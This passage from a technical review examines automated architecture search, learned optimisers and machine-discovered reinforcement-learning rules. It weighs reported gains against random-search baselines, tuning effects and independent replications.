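| AmoebaNet-A | 3,150 | 3.34% | 3.12% |
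| ENAS | 0.5 | not given | 2.89% |
| DARTS | 4 | not given | 2.76% |
| Best of 24 random designs, DARTS's space | 4 | not given | 3.29% |

The figure for Zoph and Le is a range because surveys give different lengths for the search, from two to four weeks. AmoebaNet-A's figure with cutout comes from Liu and colleagues, who retrained the network. In the same set-up, NASNet-A's figure was 2.83%.

### Random designs do nearly as well

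The last row of the table is awkward for the field. Liu and colleagues drew 24 designs at random, trained each briefly, and kept the best. Its error was only 0.53 percentage points higher than that of DARTS. Adding cutout, a change to the training recipe, lowered NASNet-A's error by 0.76 points, which is more than DARTS gained over random selection.

Training methods also affected comparisons between language models of the time. Perplexity measures how badly a model predicts text, so lower is better. On a standard collection of news text, the network module found by ENAS scored 63.1 with its inventors' code and 58.6 when Liu and colleagues trained it their way. The module found by Zoph and Le's controller scored 64.0, while other researchers got 58.8 from a well-tuned model of about the same size that used the LSTM, a module designed by hand in 1997. Much of the clear lead that the controller's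 module seemed to have over the LSTM in 2016 must therefore have come from differences in training.

Li and Talwalkar (2019), in *Random Search and Reproducibility for Neural Architecture Search*, gave random search weight sharing too and found that it matched leading published methods. They also found that nobody could repeat the published searches exactly, because none of the released code came with the random seeds, the numbers that fix a program's random choices. Most of the publications reported only the best design, presumably from a single search.

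Zoph and Le, Real and colleagues, and Liu and colleagues each compared their search method with random search, and their method did better every time. The margins were much smaller than comparisons with older hand-made networks would suggest.

### Who designed the network?

One way to estimate how much the search contributes is to compare its result with a random choice from the same space of architectures. In DARTS's space, random choice gives an error of 3.29% and the search gives 2.76%, a difference of 53 photos in a test set of 10,000. By this test, most of the design came from the people who supplied the list of operations, the idea of a repeated cell, the way the cells stack and the training recipe.

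The test is a little unfair to search, though, because if people have already excluded nearly all the bad designs, even a perfect search has little left to gain. Real and colleagues ran small experiments in three spaces of increasing size, and evolution's advantage over the reinforcement-learning controller was clearest in the largest. When people leave more bad designs in the space, more of the result is due to the search, but the search also needs more computation to avoid them. Results from narrow spaces therefore can't show whether a program could design a network with much less of the work already done by people.

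### Searching around the transformer

In 2019, So and colleagues at Google used an evolutionary search, seeded with the original transformer, to produce the Evolved Transformer. In *Do Transformer Modifications Transfer Across Implementations and Applications?*, Narang, Chung and colleagues (2021) rebuilt the Evolved Transformer and dozens of other proposed modifications in one codebase and tested them under the same conditions. Most gave no meaningful improvement. The only larger structural changes that helped were two variants of one attention method and some designs with many more weights. The rest, including the Evolved Transformer, generally did poorly.

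The changes that did help were mostly small (a different activation function, a simpler normalisation), added weights or computation, or were developed in the codebase used for the tests. The last group suggests that some published gains depend on details of the code. Narang and colleagues used the same training settings for nearly every variant, and a new structure may need its own, but a modification that works only after retuning is less useful to anyone who wants to adopt it.

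Zhao, Lu and colleagues (2026), in *Most Transformer Modifications Still Do Not Transfer at 1–3B*, repeated the exercise with 19 newer modifications in models of 1.2 billion weights. They trained the unmodified model from three random starts to measure how much scores vary by chance. After a correction for running 19 comparisons, two modifications were significantly better than the unmodified model, and one of those failed to train at 3 billion weights. One of the 19 was squared ReLU, which sets negative numbers to zero and squares the others. It comes from Primer, a transformer variant that So and colleagues found through another evolutionary search. Squared ReLU raised average accuracy on 12 tests from 48.3% to 48.8%, but, as with most human-designed modifications, the gain was not significant after the correction.

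Zhao and colleagues also found that one change to attention made the validation loss only 2.4% worse but cut accuracy on the tests by 16 points. An automated search that selects designs by loss alone could easily keep one like that.

### ASI-Arch and its 105 designs

Language models let a search go beyond a fixed set of options, because they can propose a new structure and write the code for it. *Neural Architecture Discovery via Autonomous Evolution* (Xu, Liu and colleagues, 2025) describes one such system, ASI-Arch. The first version of the paper, titled *AlphaGo Moment for Model Architecture Discovery*, claimed 106 record-setting designs, and the revised version claims 105.

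All of them are forms of linear attention. Ordinary attention compares every word with all earlier ones, so doubling the length of a text roughly quadruples the comparisons. Linear attention instead keeps a memory of fixed size and updates it word by word, which takes less computation but loses information. The search started from DeltaNet, a human-designed model that corrects its memory whenever it predicts badly.

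ASI-Arch ran 1,773 experiments on models with 20 million weights, and 1,350 of the candidates beat DeltaNet. The team retrained about 150 of them with 340 million weights, called 105 of these state of the art, and scaled five up to 1.3 billion weights. The whole project used about 20,000 GPU-hours, or roughly 830 GPU-days. The best of the five averaged 0.97 points more than DeltaNet across 14 accuracy tests, compared with a gain of 0.34 points for Mamba2, a strong human-designed architecture.

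The result is real but much smaller than the original title implied. The five finalists gained 0.56 points on average, and the weakest did worse than Mamba2. The average gain was 0.77 points on the tests that guided the search, but 0.29 on six new tests. Xu and colleagues take the second figure as evidence against overfitting. It does suggest that some of the gain is real, but the gain fell by more than half, as one would expect after picking winners by noisy scores.

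The finalists also trained 18% to 32% more slowly than DeltaNet and needed at least 42% more memory. All the models learned from the same amount of text, so with equal training time DeltaNet could have processed more and might have closed part of the gap. The number 105 is also a poor measure of the search's quality. About three quarters of all attempts beat DeltaNet in the small test, so a search could find more such designs just by running longer.

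ASI-Arch could write structures that were not on any predefined list, and Xu and colleagues say it moves beyond "human-defined spaces". But people chose linear attention, the starting design and the tests, and supplied a knowledge base distilled from about 100 research papers. When a language model traced the ideas in the 105 designs, it attributed 48.6% to that literature, 44.8% to lessons from earlier experiments and 6.6% to original invention. A language model is a questionable judge of originality, but the designs do mostly recombine familiar parts such as gates and convolutions. The hand-built software around the language model also mattered. With the same language model and 120 attempts each, ASI-Arch produced valid designs 37.4% of the time, against 8.3% for OpenEvolve, a general-purpose search program.

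*ASI-Evolve* (2026) describes a similar system that also starts from about 100 papers on efficient architectures and extends the search to training data and training algorithms.

### Sixteen agents and a larger test

In October 2026, *Building AI Research Teams for Autonomous Discovery of Linear Attention Architectures* (Liu, An and colleagues, 2026) reported a more careful comparison, using 16 copies of GPT-6 Astra, OpenAI's flagship model, as a research team. Each agent had a profile from a different field, such as adaptive filtering or dynamical systems. Over 80 rounds, 63 of the agents' designs reached training and testing at 150 million weights. No design could take more than 1.2 times as long per training step as the baseline, Gated DeltaNet-2. All models got the same total computation, so a model that used more computation per word had to learn from less text. This removes the main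 unfairness in the ASI-Arch comparison.

The winner, Context-First DeltaNet, changes how the model updates its memory. The baseline stores associations in a matrix, and what it retrieves depends on the current word. The new design adds a vector that contributes the same information whatever the word is. When their combined prediction is wrong, the model updates the vector first, then fits the matrix to the remaining error. An earlier proposal updated the matrix first, which improved text prediction but hurt reasoning and retrieval, so another agent reversed the order.

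With 1.3 billion weights and trained on about 87 billion tokens of text, the new design beat the baseline in every category. Common-sense accuracy rose from 52.7% to 54.5%, though the best of the other hand-made designs reached 53.9%. The gain in retrieving facts hidden in a long text shrank between the search and the final test. The score rose from 28.9% to 50.0% on the simplified measure that guided the search, but only from 25.8% to 29.8% on the full test at the same model size, and from 66.9% to 67.3% in the larger model.

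Liu and colleagues also ran a search that rewarded only text prediction. The winning architecture predicted one of the two text collections much better, but did worse on the other and on reasoning and retrieval. As they point out, Karpathy's autoresearch relies on a single score of this kind.

People still set the depth, width, training data and optimiser, and the search could change only the part of each layer that mixes information between words. People also designed the team, and its design seems to matter. Without the scientific profiles, the best architecture the team found scored about half as high on the search's own measure of improvement, although Liu and colleagues appear to have run each version of the team only once.

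### What the leading models use

Developers of the strongest closed models have published very little about how they chose the architectures. OpenAI withheld even the model's size from its 2023 report on GPT-4, and outsiders can't tell whether automated search has helped design GPT-4's successors or rival models from Anthropic and Google. Developers of open-weight models publish more. The technical reports on Llama 3 and DeepSeek-V3 describe transformers with modifications devised by engineers, and neither mentions an automated architecture search.

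One small part of these models is linked to automated search. In 2017, a search over activation functions at Google found Swish, which multiplies a number $x$ by $1/(1+e^{-x})$. Others had already proposed the same formula. Noam Shazeer, one of the transformer's inventors, later combined Swish with a gate by hand. The result, SwiGLU, was among the few changes that helped in the tests by Narang and colleagues, and Llama models use it.

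## Learning the optimiser that trains a network

An optimiser is the part of a training program that turns the gradients at each step into changes to the weights. Meta trained Llama 3 with an optimiser called AdamW, and DeepSeek used it for V3. AdamW is a small modification of Adam, which Diederik Kingma and Jimmy Ba published in 2014, and people designed both. Clune expected automated search to replace this kind of human design. Optimisers are a fairly clean test of that prediction, because every network needs one and a better one would save computation on every run.

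Plain gradient descent uses only a weight's current gradient $g$ and the learning rate $\eta$. Adam also keeps two running averages for every weight:

$$m_t = \beta_1 m_{t-1} + (1-\beta_1)\, g_t, \qquad v_t = \beta_2 v_{t-1} + (1-\beta_2)\, g_t^2, \qquad w_t = w_{t-1} - \eta\, \frac{m_t}{\sqrt{v_t}+\epsilon}$$

Here $m$ averages recent gradients and $v$ averages their squares. The numbers $\beta_1$ and $\beta_2$, often 0.9 and 0.999, set how slowly the averages change, and the tiny $\epsilon$ prevents division by zero. Early in training, Adam corrects both averages for having started at zero. If a weight's gradients keep the same sign and size, $m/\sqrt{v}$ is close to one in size and the weight moves by about $\eta$, however large the gradients are. If they keep changing sign, $m$ shrinks while $v$ doesn't, and the weight barely moves. AdamW adds weight decay, which pulls every weight slightly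 towards zero at each step.

### A network in place of the formula

Andrychowicz, Denil and colleagues (2016), in *Learning to learn by gradient descent by gradient descent*, replaced such formulas with a small neural network $u$:

$$w_t = w_{t-1} + u(g_t, h_{t-1}; \phi)$$

The optimiser network takes in a weight's gradient and a memory $h$ of earlier gradients, and outputs the change to that weight. The outer loop trains $\phi$, the optimiser network's own weights. A network that handled all the weights together would be enormous, so the researchers applied one small network to each weight separately, with the same $\phi$ but a separate memory. The memory lets it average gradients over time, as Adam does, or use a rule nobody has thought of.

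In one experiment, they trained it on repeated runs of a single small task. A network with 20 hidden neurons learned to recognise handwritten digits for 100 steps, and the outer loop adjusted $\phi$ to lower the sum of the losses along the way. The learned optimiser then reduced the loss faster than Adam and other hand-designed rules with tuned learning rates. It kept its lead when the runs lasted 200 steps, and also when the network had 40 neurons or a second hidden layer. But it failed once the researchers replaced the smooth activation function with ReLU, which sets negative numbers to zero. Adam works with either function. (It was also Adam that trained $\phi$.)

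### Differentiating through a training run

To improve $\phi$, the outer loop needs to know how a small change in it would alter the loss after $T$ steps. One method stores the whole run and differentiates through it with the chain rule. Because $\phi$ affects every step, its influence at step $k$ on the final weights includes a long product:

$$\frac{\partial w_T}{\partial w_{T-1}} \cdot \frac{\partial w_{T-1}}{\partial w_{T-2}} \cdots \frac{\partial w_{k+1}}{\partial w_k}$$

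The single-weight model from the learning-rate example shows the difficulty. Every factor in the product is $1-2\eta$, the model's multiplier per step. With a learning rate of 1.05, the factor is −1.1, and the product is about 117 after 50 steps and has 42 digits after 1,000. With a learning rate of 0.3, the factor is 0.4, and the product is about $10^{-20}$ after 50 steps, so the early steps seem to have had no effect. In a real network, the factors are matrices that change from step to step, but their product can explode or vanish in the same way over thousands of steps.

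Andrychowicz and colleagues kept the product short by cutting each run into pieces of 20 steps. Goldie and colleagues note that this biases the result, because it ignores any effect an update has after its piece ends. For example, lowering the learning rate often reduces the loss immediately, because smaller steps are less noisy, but it slows later progress, and most of that slowdown falls outside the 20 steps.

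The other method, called evolution strategies, estimates the effect by random perturbation. It adds a small random change $\epsilon_i$ to $\phi$, runs training with $\phi+\epsilon_i$ and again with $\phi-\epsilon_i$, and compares the losses $L$. With $P$ such pairs and perturbations of standard deviation $\sigma$, the estimated gradient is

$$\hat{g} = \frac{1}{2\sigma^2 P} \sum_{i=1}^{P} \epsilon_i \left[ L(\phi+\epsilon_i) - L(\phi-\epsilon_i) \right]$$

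If one pair ends with losses of 2.9 and 3.1, the outer loop moves $\phi$ towards the perturbation that gave 2.9. This uses only the losses, so it avoids computing the long product. Averaging over many perturbations also helps where a tiny change in $\phi$ determines whether a run diverges. However, the estimate is noisy, and each pair requires two training runs. A later variant updates $\phi$ about every 50 steps and carries the earlier perturbations forward, which removes the bias from cutting a run into pieces.

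### VeLO and its 4,000 TPU-months

Google's *VeLO* (Metz, Harrison and colleagues, 2022) was the largest attempt at a learned optimiser. It used evolution strategies with full-length runs, and training the optimiser took about 4,000 TPU-months (a TPU is Google's chip for machine learning). *Celo2* (Moudgil, Knyazev and Belilovsky, 2026) estimates that this was roughly ten times the computation used for GPT-3.

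VeLO applies two networks to each block of weights, such as one layer's matrix. The larger network takes in the current loss, the fraction of the run completed and averages of the gradients. It outputs the weights of a tiny network, with two layers of four neurons, which computes the change to each individual weight. The tiny network has to take little compute because it runs once per weight at every step. For meta-training, a program generated tasks by combining architectures, datasets and losses at random, and some of the tasks were to train other learned optimisers.

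On 83 small test tasks, VeLO was always faster than Adam with a tuned learning rate. It was more than four times as fast on about half of them and more than 16 times as fast on 14%. It beat an Adam variant called NAdamW on over 85% of the tasks, although NAdamW had 1,000 trials per task, each with different settings, and VeLO had one. VeLO raised its step size early in a run and lowered it towards the end, a schedule that engineers usually program by hand.

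These tasks resembled the ones in its meta-training. VeLO fell behind on models with more than about 500 million weights and on runs near or above 200,000 steps. On a language model with 8 billion weights, it was unstable and did worse than an untuned, hand-designed optimiser. A faster optimiser would save the most money on large models.

In *Is Scaling Learned Optimizers Worth It?*, Rezk, Antoniou and colleagues (2023) independently tested VeLO against five hand-designed optimisers with default settings, on four tasks from a public benchmark, MLCommons. Within the time limit, Adam reached the training target in all four tasks and VeLO in one. But on validation data, VeLO reached the target in three tasks, NAdamW in two and Adam in one. Rezk and colleagues think this may be because several of the tasks reward stopping before the network has fully fitted its training data, which accidentally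 favours a slower optimiser.

They also disputed the claim that VeLO needs no tuning, because its user has to state the length of the run in advance. When they gave it a length 25% shorter, VeLO reached a training target it had previously missed, but missed the one it had previously reached.

Metz and colleagues had trained VeLO specifically to lower the training loss, so doing worse than Adam with default settings on that measure is good evidence that VeLO transfers poorly. But the comparison covered only four tasks, and most users care more about validation results than about training loss. Metz and colleagues had also found VeLO at least as good as a tuned Adam on five of six tasks from an early version of the same benchmark, so the question isn't settled.

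### Searching for a formula

An outer loop can also search over short programs, which produces a formula that people can read. AutoML-Zero, which Esteban Real and three colleagues at Google published in 2020, evolved whole learning algorithms rather than only optimisers. Each candidate had three functions: one set up its memory, one made a prediction from an example, and one changed the memory once given the right answer. All three started empty, and evolution filled them by adding, removing and altering instructions drawn from 65 mostly elementary mathematical operations. It used the same ageing-population method as the architecture search that found AmoebaNet.

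The search rediscovered linear regression trained by gradient descent, and then a two-layer neural network trained by backpropagation, the standard way to compute gradients layer by layer. On small image tasks, it then found several known techniques, including adding noise to the inputs, rescaling gradients and averaging the weights over training. The best program beat a hand-designed two-layer network.

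This is impressive for a search that started with empty programs, but the set-up helped a good deal. The three functions already separated predicting from learning, and a fixed loop called them in the right order for every example. A single instruction could multiply a matrix by a vector, which is most of what a small neural network does. When the researchers scored candidates on just one task, programs could evolve with the solution stored as constants. Learning evolved only when they used many tasks, for which no single set of constants would work. The tasks used shrunken pictures and only two categories, so that the search could score enormous numbers of programs.

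Lion, which Google researchers published in 2023, came from a narrower search over optimisers alone. Even starting from hand-designed optimisers, it needed the 30,000 evaluations per run that Goldie and colleagues cite. People then simplified the winning program by removing redundant parts. Apart from weight decay, the result is

$$w_t = w_{t-1} - \eta\, \mathrm{sign}(0.9\, m_{t-1} + 0.1\, g_t), \qquad m_t = 0.99\, m_{t-1} + 0.01\, g_t$$

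The sign function returns 1 for positive numbers and −1 for negative ones, so every weight moves by exactly $\eta$. The table shows how two weights change in one step late in training. Both optimisers start with the same stored average $m$, and Adam uses $\beta_2 = 0.99$. The learning rate is 0.001 for Adam and 0.0001 for Lion, since engineers usually set Lion's three to ten times lower.

| | Weight with steady gradients | Weight with noisy gradients |
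|---|---|---|
| Stored average $m$ | 0.2 | 0.2 |
| Stored average of squares $v$ (Adam only) | 0.04 | 0.25 |
| New gradient | 0.2 | −1.0 |
| $0.9m + 0.1g$ | 0.2 | 0.08 |
| Adam's change | −0.001 | −0.00016 |
| Lion's change | −0.0001 | −0.0001 |

Adam moves the steady weight more than six times as far as the noisy one, while Lion moves both equally. Lion doesn't need $v$, so it stores one extra number per weight where Adam stores two. People had already studied sign-based rules, and one of them, Signum, differs from Lion mainly in using a single averaging rate. The search found a useful variation of a known kind of rule. Google has used Lion in production, including in a system that predicts clicks on search ads.

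### Muon and the well-tuned baseline

The most successful new optimiser of recent years, Muon, came from people. Keller Jordan and several collaborators published it in 2024. Adam and Lion treat each weight separately, but the weights in a layer form a matrix, and so do their averaged gradients. Suppose that this average is

$$M = \begin{pmatrix} 3 & 1 \\ 1 & 3 \end{pmatrix}$$

$M$ combines two patterns of change. One moves all four weights together, with strength 4, and the other moves the diagonal weights up and the other two down, with strength 2. Muon makes the strengths roughly equal, which turns $M$ into the matrix with ones on the diagonal and zeros elsewhere. This operation is called orthogonalisation, and Muon approximates it with a few rounds of matrix multiplication. Patterns that are weak in the gradient but still useful then get a full-sized step. Lion's sign function would turn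 $M$ into a matrix of four ones, which contains only the first pattern.

New optimisers are typically claimed to train language models 1.4 to 2 times as fast as AdamW. Wen, Hall and colleagues (2025) found in *Fantastic Pretraining Optimizers and Where to Find Them* that many of these claims relied on a badly tuned AdamW. In a widely copied recipe for small language models, changing only the learning rate made AdamW almost twice as fast, a gain as large as most of the claimed ones. *Navigating LLM Valley* (2026), a survey, lists nine groups of settings to tune for a fair AdamW baseline and recommends comparable tuning budgets across optimisers.

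Wen and colleagues tuned eleven optimisers by varying one setting at a time until no single change helped. They measured speed by the amount of text needed, so an optimiser is 1.3 times as fast as AdamW if it reaches the same loss after 10 billion tokens instead of 13 billion. No optimiser was more than 1.4 times as fast as AdamW. Muon and others that work on whole matrices were about 1.3 times as fast in models of up to 520 million weights, but only about 1.1 times as fast at 1.2 billion. At that size, the lower loss no longer led to better results on other tests. Average accuracy on ten of them was 66.98% with Muon and 67.15% with AdamW. Lion was never more than 5% slower than AdamW and was sometimes a little faster, though it did relatively worse as models grew.

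A second large comparison, *Benchmarking Optimizers for Large Language Model Pretraining* (Semenov, Pagliardini and Jaggi, 2025), gave a different ranking. Semenov and colleagues trained 2,900 models, and for those with 720 million weights the best optimisers were AdEMAMix and MARS, two hand-designed relatives of Adam. Wen and colleagues had found Muon better than MARS. They attribute much of the disagreement to batch size, the amount of text that a program averages over to compute each gradient, and some of it to tuning. Semenov and colleagues also found that Lion improved greatly with larger batches. With small batches, the gradients are noisy and their signs are often wrong.

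Moonshot AI still trained Kimi K2, a model with about a trillion weights, with a variant of Muon, and the developers of GLM-4.5 used Muon as well. Wen and colleagues project that Muon would do slightly worse than AdamW at 7 billion weights, but they extrapolate from 16 runs with much smaller models. The companies' choices are weak evidence that Muon is better for large models, since nobody has published a version of Kimi K2 trained with AdamW for comparison.

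### Learned optimisers that borrow from Muon

Neither benchmark included an optimiser that is itself a neural network, so the evidence on the newest ones comes from their inventors. Moudgil and colleagues trained Celo2 in 4.5 GPU-hours, on four tasks that used pictures of eight by eight pixels. They then used it to train a language model with 1.3 billion weights, about a million times larger than the networks in Celo2's meta-training. They reported a lower loss than with AdamW or VeLO.

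Much of this improvement came from giving the network less to learn. VeLO chose its own step sizes, but with Celo2 an engineer sets the learning rate and its schedule. Celo2 also rescales every update to a standard size, applies Muon's orthogonalisation to it, and uses AdamW for some of the weights. One version differs from Muon only by using a learned network where Muon uses an average of past gradients. Moudgil and colleagues report that Celo2 had a lower loss than Muon for most of a run with a 124-million-weight model. Wen and colleagues warn against judging optimisers by their loss partway through a run, because rankings can reverse when the learning rate falls near the end.

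The AdamW baseline may also have been weak. Moudgil and colleagues usually tried learning rates no higher than 0.001 for every optimiser, but Wen and colleagues found that 0.008 worked best for AdamW on a model with 130 million weights. The best value may have been different for Moudgil and colleagues' models and data, but a wider search might have improved AdamW's results.

*Efficient Long-Horizon Learning for Learned Optimization* (Huang, Thérien and colleagues, 2026) introduces ELO, a different way to train such optimisers. Ordinary meta-training repeatedly restarts runs from random weights, so most of the training goes to early steps that the optimiser already handles well. ELO saves the point where a run reached its lowest loss and starts 80% of later runs from a saved point. Since this alone made meta-training unstable, the learned optimiser first imitates a hand-designed one and only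 gradually takes over. Muon turned out to be the best hand-designed optimiser for Celo2 to imitate.

After less than seven GPU-hours of meta-training, the ELO version of Celo2 beat both AdamW and Muon on language models with 30 million and 124 million weights, but Muon won at 1.3 billion. The result at 124 million is slightly biased in the ELO version's favour, because Huang and colleagues used that task to choose the 80% figure from three candidates. They acknowledge that their optimisers transfer to larger models less well than strong hand-designed ones.

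The historical premise that learned parts beat hand-designed ones has not held for optimisers so far. Learned rules can win on small models, and Lion roughly matches AdamW while using less memory, but the evidence for large language models favours hand-designed rules. The best learned optimiser copies a hand-designed rule during its training and contains part of that rule afterwards.

The comparison with vision suggests why. A network that learns visual features can be trained on a million labelled photos, each taking a fraction of a second to process. For a learned optimiser, one example is an entire training run, and nobody can afford thousands of runs of a large language model. The outer loop therefore uses tiny models, and the rule it learns may not carry over to large ones. People test their ideas on small models too, but they can add a mathematical reason to expect an idea to work on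 larger ones, as with Muon's treatment of matrices.

This may be a limit of present compute budgets. VeLO used an enormous amount of compute, but its architecture transferred badly. Celo2 and ELO transfer better but used only a few GPU-hours. Huang and colleagues consider meta-training on a much larger scale crucial, but lacked the compute to try it.

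## Machine-found learning rules, and learning inside a trained network

Automated search has worked better for reinforcement learning than for large language model optimisers. In 2025, a team at Google DeepMind published DiscoRL, a method for finding learning rules. Agents trained with one of its rules scored higher on a standard set of 57 Atari games than agents trained with any published hand-designed rule. This is the best evidence so far for Clune's claim that search could replace hand-designed learning algorithms.

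Researchers use the word "meta-learning" for two different things. In the first, which includes DiscoRL, an outer loop finds a learning rule that people then use to train new agents from scratch. In the second, training produces a single network that can learn a new task while its weights stay fixed. The network stores what it has learned in its activations, the temporary numbers it computes from its input. A language model does this when it picks up an invented word from an example in its prompt. People can apply a discovered rule to an agent with a different structure, but they can't do that with learning that happens inside one network's activations.

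### A rule that decides what to predict

Most reinforcement learning algorithms train an agent to predict as well as to act, and the usual prediction is a value function. In the racing game, with a reward of 1 for finishing and a discount factor of 0.9, a position one move from the finish has a value of 1, a position two moves away 0.9, and a position three moves away 0.81. An agent can learn these values by bootstrapping, which means moving its estimate for each position towards the reward it just received plus 0.9 times its estimate for the next position. It then makes an action more likely if the result was better than it had predicted.

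Oh, Hessel and colleagues (2020), in *Discovering Reinforcement Learning Algorithms*, tried to find a replacement for both the value function and bootstrapping. Their rule, Learned Policy Gradient or LPG, requires an agent to output its action probabilities and a vector $y$ of 30 numbers whose meaning nobody sets. The rule is itself a recurrent network. It reads 20 steps of the agent's experience backwards, so later events can affect how it treats an earlier action. For each step it receives the reward, the discount factor, a flag for the end of the episode, the probability that the agent had given to its chosen action, and the vectors for the current and next states. It outputs two targets, $\hat{\pi}$ and $\hat{y}$, and the agent's weights $\theta$ change according to

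$$\Delta\theta \propto \hat{\pi}\,\nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta(a|s) \;-\; \alpha_y \nabla_\theta D_{KL}\big(y_\theta(s)\,\|\,\hat{y}\big)$$

A positive $\hat{\pi}$ makes the chosen action $a$ more likely in state $s$, and a negative one makes it less likely. The second term moves the agent's vector towards $\hat{y}$. Here $D_{KL}$ measures how much two probability distributions differ, and $\alpha_y$ sets the term's weight. The rule never receives the screen image or the list of possible actions, so it can train agents for very different games.

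Finding such a rule is hard because $\hat{y}$ has no effect on behaviour until the rule uses $y$ to compute $\hat{\pi}$, and using $y$ doesn't help until $y$ carries some information. The search was unstable until Oh and colleagues added several penalties for extreme outputs. They used 15 small environments, mostly grids with good and bad objects to collect. After the search, a small separate network could predict the true values of states from $y$ for several discount factors, while an ordinary value function holds the values for only one. The search had found something like a value function, but with more information in it. When the researchers supplied an ordinary value function and searched only for the rest of the rule, the result was much worse.

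Agents trained with LPG beat human scores on 14 Atari games, although the search had used only grids and short chains of choices. Overall, they still scored lower than agents trained with A2C, a standard hand-designed method, and people had to choose settings such as the learning rate for the new games.

### DiscoRL

The 2025 *Nature* paper by Oh, Kemaev and colleagues kept the basic idea and enlarged nearly everything. Its agent makes two predictions without preset meaning, one about the current observation and one about each possible action. It also makes two predictions whose meanings people fixed, the value of each action and a forecast of the agent's own policy. The learning rule, called the meta-network, reads a stretch of experience backwards and outputs targets for the action probabilities and for the two predictions without preset meaning.

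The meta-network starts with random weights, so at first its targets are useless. Many agents then play different games and all learn from the same meta-network. After a number of updates, the program measures how well the agents play and changes the meta-network's weights $\eta$ along the gradient

$$\nabla_\eta J \approx \mathbb{E}\big[(\nabla_\eta \theta)\,(\nabla_\theta J)\big]$$

Here $J$ is the reward an agent collects. $\nabla_\theta J$ measures how the agent's weights affect its reward, and $\nabla_\eta \theta$ measures how a slightly different rule would have changed those weights. Computing the second requires differentiating through a window of agent updates, as with learned optimisers. Averaging over agents in many games favours changes to the rule that help learning in general over changes that help with one game.

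The first rule, Disco57, came from 128 agents playing the 57 Atari games. According to the summary *[Paper Notes] Discovering state-of-the-art reinforcement learning algorithms* (2026), it reached an interquartile mean of 13.86. To compute this, researchers rescale each score so that random play counts as 0 and a human reference score as 1, drop the lowest and highest quarters, and average the rest. If eight games gave 0.2, 0.9, 1.5, 3, 8, 12, 40 and 100, the interquartile mean would be about 6.1, while the ordinary mean, inflated by two games, would be 20.7. Disco57 beat the earlier hand-designed methods, including MuZero, which plans ahead using a learned model of the game. It needed less running time than MuZero.

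The 13.86 is in one sense a training score because, although the agents were new, the search had chosen the rule for how well it worked on those same games. Designers of rival methods had also spent years testing their ideas on Atari, so the comparison is fairer than it looks. Games that played no part in the search are still a better test. The search for a second rule, Disco103, added two more collections of environments, ProcGen and DMLab-30.

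| Benchmark | Disco57 | Disco103 |
|---|---|---|
| Atari | Used in the search; 13.86 | Used in the search; similar |
| ProcGen, games with randomly generated levels | New; beat published methods | Used in the search; better |
| Crafter, a survival game | New; competitive | New; human level |
| NetHack, a dungeon game | New; third on a 2021 contest's leaderboard | New; better |
| Sokoban, a box-pushing puzzle | New; below Disco103 | New; close to MuZero |

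The NetHack result is impressive because the agents had no hand-made subtasks or extra rewards for that game. Neither search used Crafter, NetHack or Sokoban, so these games allow a fair comparison of the two rules, and Disco103 did better on all three. Oh and colleagues attribute the improvement to more numerous, varied and complex environments. But the search for Disco103 also used about 123,000 processor-core hours, against 66,000 for Disco57, so this comparison alone can't separate the effect of the environments from the effect of more computation.

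Even the larger search used less than a twentieth of VeLO's 4,000 TPU-months, if we count each core as a whole chip. Generalising was also easier for DiscoRL than for the learned optimisers, because it learned on full-sized games and was then used to train agents for other games.

DiscoRL's free predictions often rose sharply before large rewards and other important events. They also carried information about how random the agent's future actions would be, so they were not simply a copy of the value function. When the researchers changed the predictions for later steps, the targets for earlier steps also changed, which showed that the rule had developed its own form of bootstrapping.

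People still chose the games and designed the agent's network, the two predictions with fixed meanings, the way agents move towards their targets, and the procedure for improving the meta-network. The strongest results come from games with a fixed list of actions, and it is unclear how well such a rule would train a robot, whose movements vary continuously.

### What outsiders found

DeepMind released the weights of Disco103, so others could test it. In *Self-discovering RL in the Era of Experience*, Luo (2026) rewrote the rule in different software and got outputs within 0.002% of the original's. Disco103 keeps a memory of the agent's training so far. When Luo erased this memory after every update in Catch, a simple game with a paddle and a falling ball, agents learned well across only a thousandfold range of reward sizes, down from a millionfold range.

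Luo also reversed the effect of the controls in the middle of training. When both methods stored the same amount of old experience, agents using Disco103 recovered slightly less well than agents using DQN, a hand-designed method from the 2010s that estimates the value of each action. The Disco103 agents seemed to recover better in a comparison where the two methods stored different amounts.

Gaspard (2026), in *GREMLIN*, compared Disco103 with DQN on six human-designed tasks, and Disco103 did better on two, the Atari games Qbert and Seaquest. These agents were small, trained for four million steps instead of 200 million, and received the contents of the game's memory instead of its pictures. The result hardly contradicts the one in *Nature*, but it suggests that a researcher with a small problem should test Disco103 before switching to it. Gaspard also repeated the discovery procedure on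 a small scale, with 16 artificial games and about 616 GPU-hours. On all six tasks, the new rule trained agents better than an untrained meta-network did, but worse than DQN did.

In cooperative games, the task keeps changing because the partner is also learning, and the search for Disco103 did not include such games. *From Single-Agent Self-Discovery to Multi-Agent Adaptation* (Luo and Li, 2026) tested Disco103 on agents that cook together in a small kitchen. Agents trained with MAPPO, a standard method for teams, scored 18.49 with their usual partner but 2.99 with unfamiliar ones, while agents trained with Disco103 scored 9.96 with unfamiliar partners. In a navigation task, Disco103 trailed MAPPO at first and overtook it only after eight times as much training. Nobody outside DeepMind appears to have repeated the search for Disco103 at its original scale.

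### Rules that people can read

DiscoRL's rule is a large network, and even its inventors only partly understand how it works. In *Discovered Policy Optimisation*, Lu, Kuba and colleagues (2022) searched for a much smaller rule. They started from PPO, a popular hand-designed method that limits how far the agent's behaviour can move in one round of updates. Suppose an action did better than expected, and the agent chose it 10% of the time before the update. With the usual limit of 20%, PPO stops rewarding further increases once the probability reaches 12%.

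The researchers replaced this limit with a small network. Its inputs are the ratio of the new probability to the old one (1.2 in the example) and the advantage, which is how much better the action did than expected. They trained the network with evolution strategies on simulated robots. They also designed it so that steady improvement would be mathematically guaranteed if each update were solved exactly. A version that started from random weights learned to cut off the incentive at a certain ratio, much as PPO does. The version that started near PPO performed better.

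Lu and colleagues then plotted what this network did and wrote a short formula that has the same main features and that others can read and modify. Agents trained with the formula beat agents trained with PPO, including on robots that the search had not used.

Goldie and colleagues compared several ways to find learning rules. They trained networks directly, trained second networks to imitate the first, searched for formulas that did the same, and asked OpenAI's o3-mini language model to write new rules. The language model started from a hand-designed algorithm and received the score of each attempt.

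The language model's replacements for PPO's limit did worst on the tasks used in the search and best on other tasks. They stayed close to PPO, which already works in many settings. The language model was clearly best at designing a simple optimiser, helped by a learning rate that the researchers tuned for each task. It failed badly with an optimiser that had about 20 unusual inputs, and many of the programs it wrote crashed. For a recurrent version of that optimiser, its best proposal was nearly the same as Adam. The researchers could not use it to improve LPG, because no hand-designed algorithm has the same inputs and outputs to start from.

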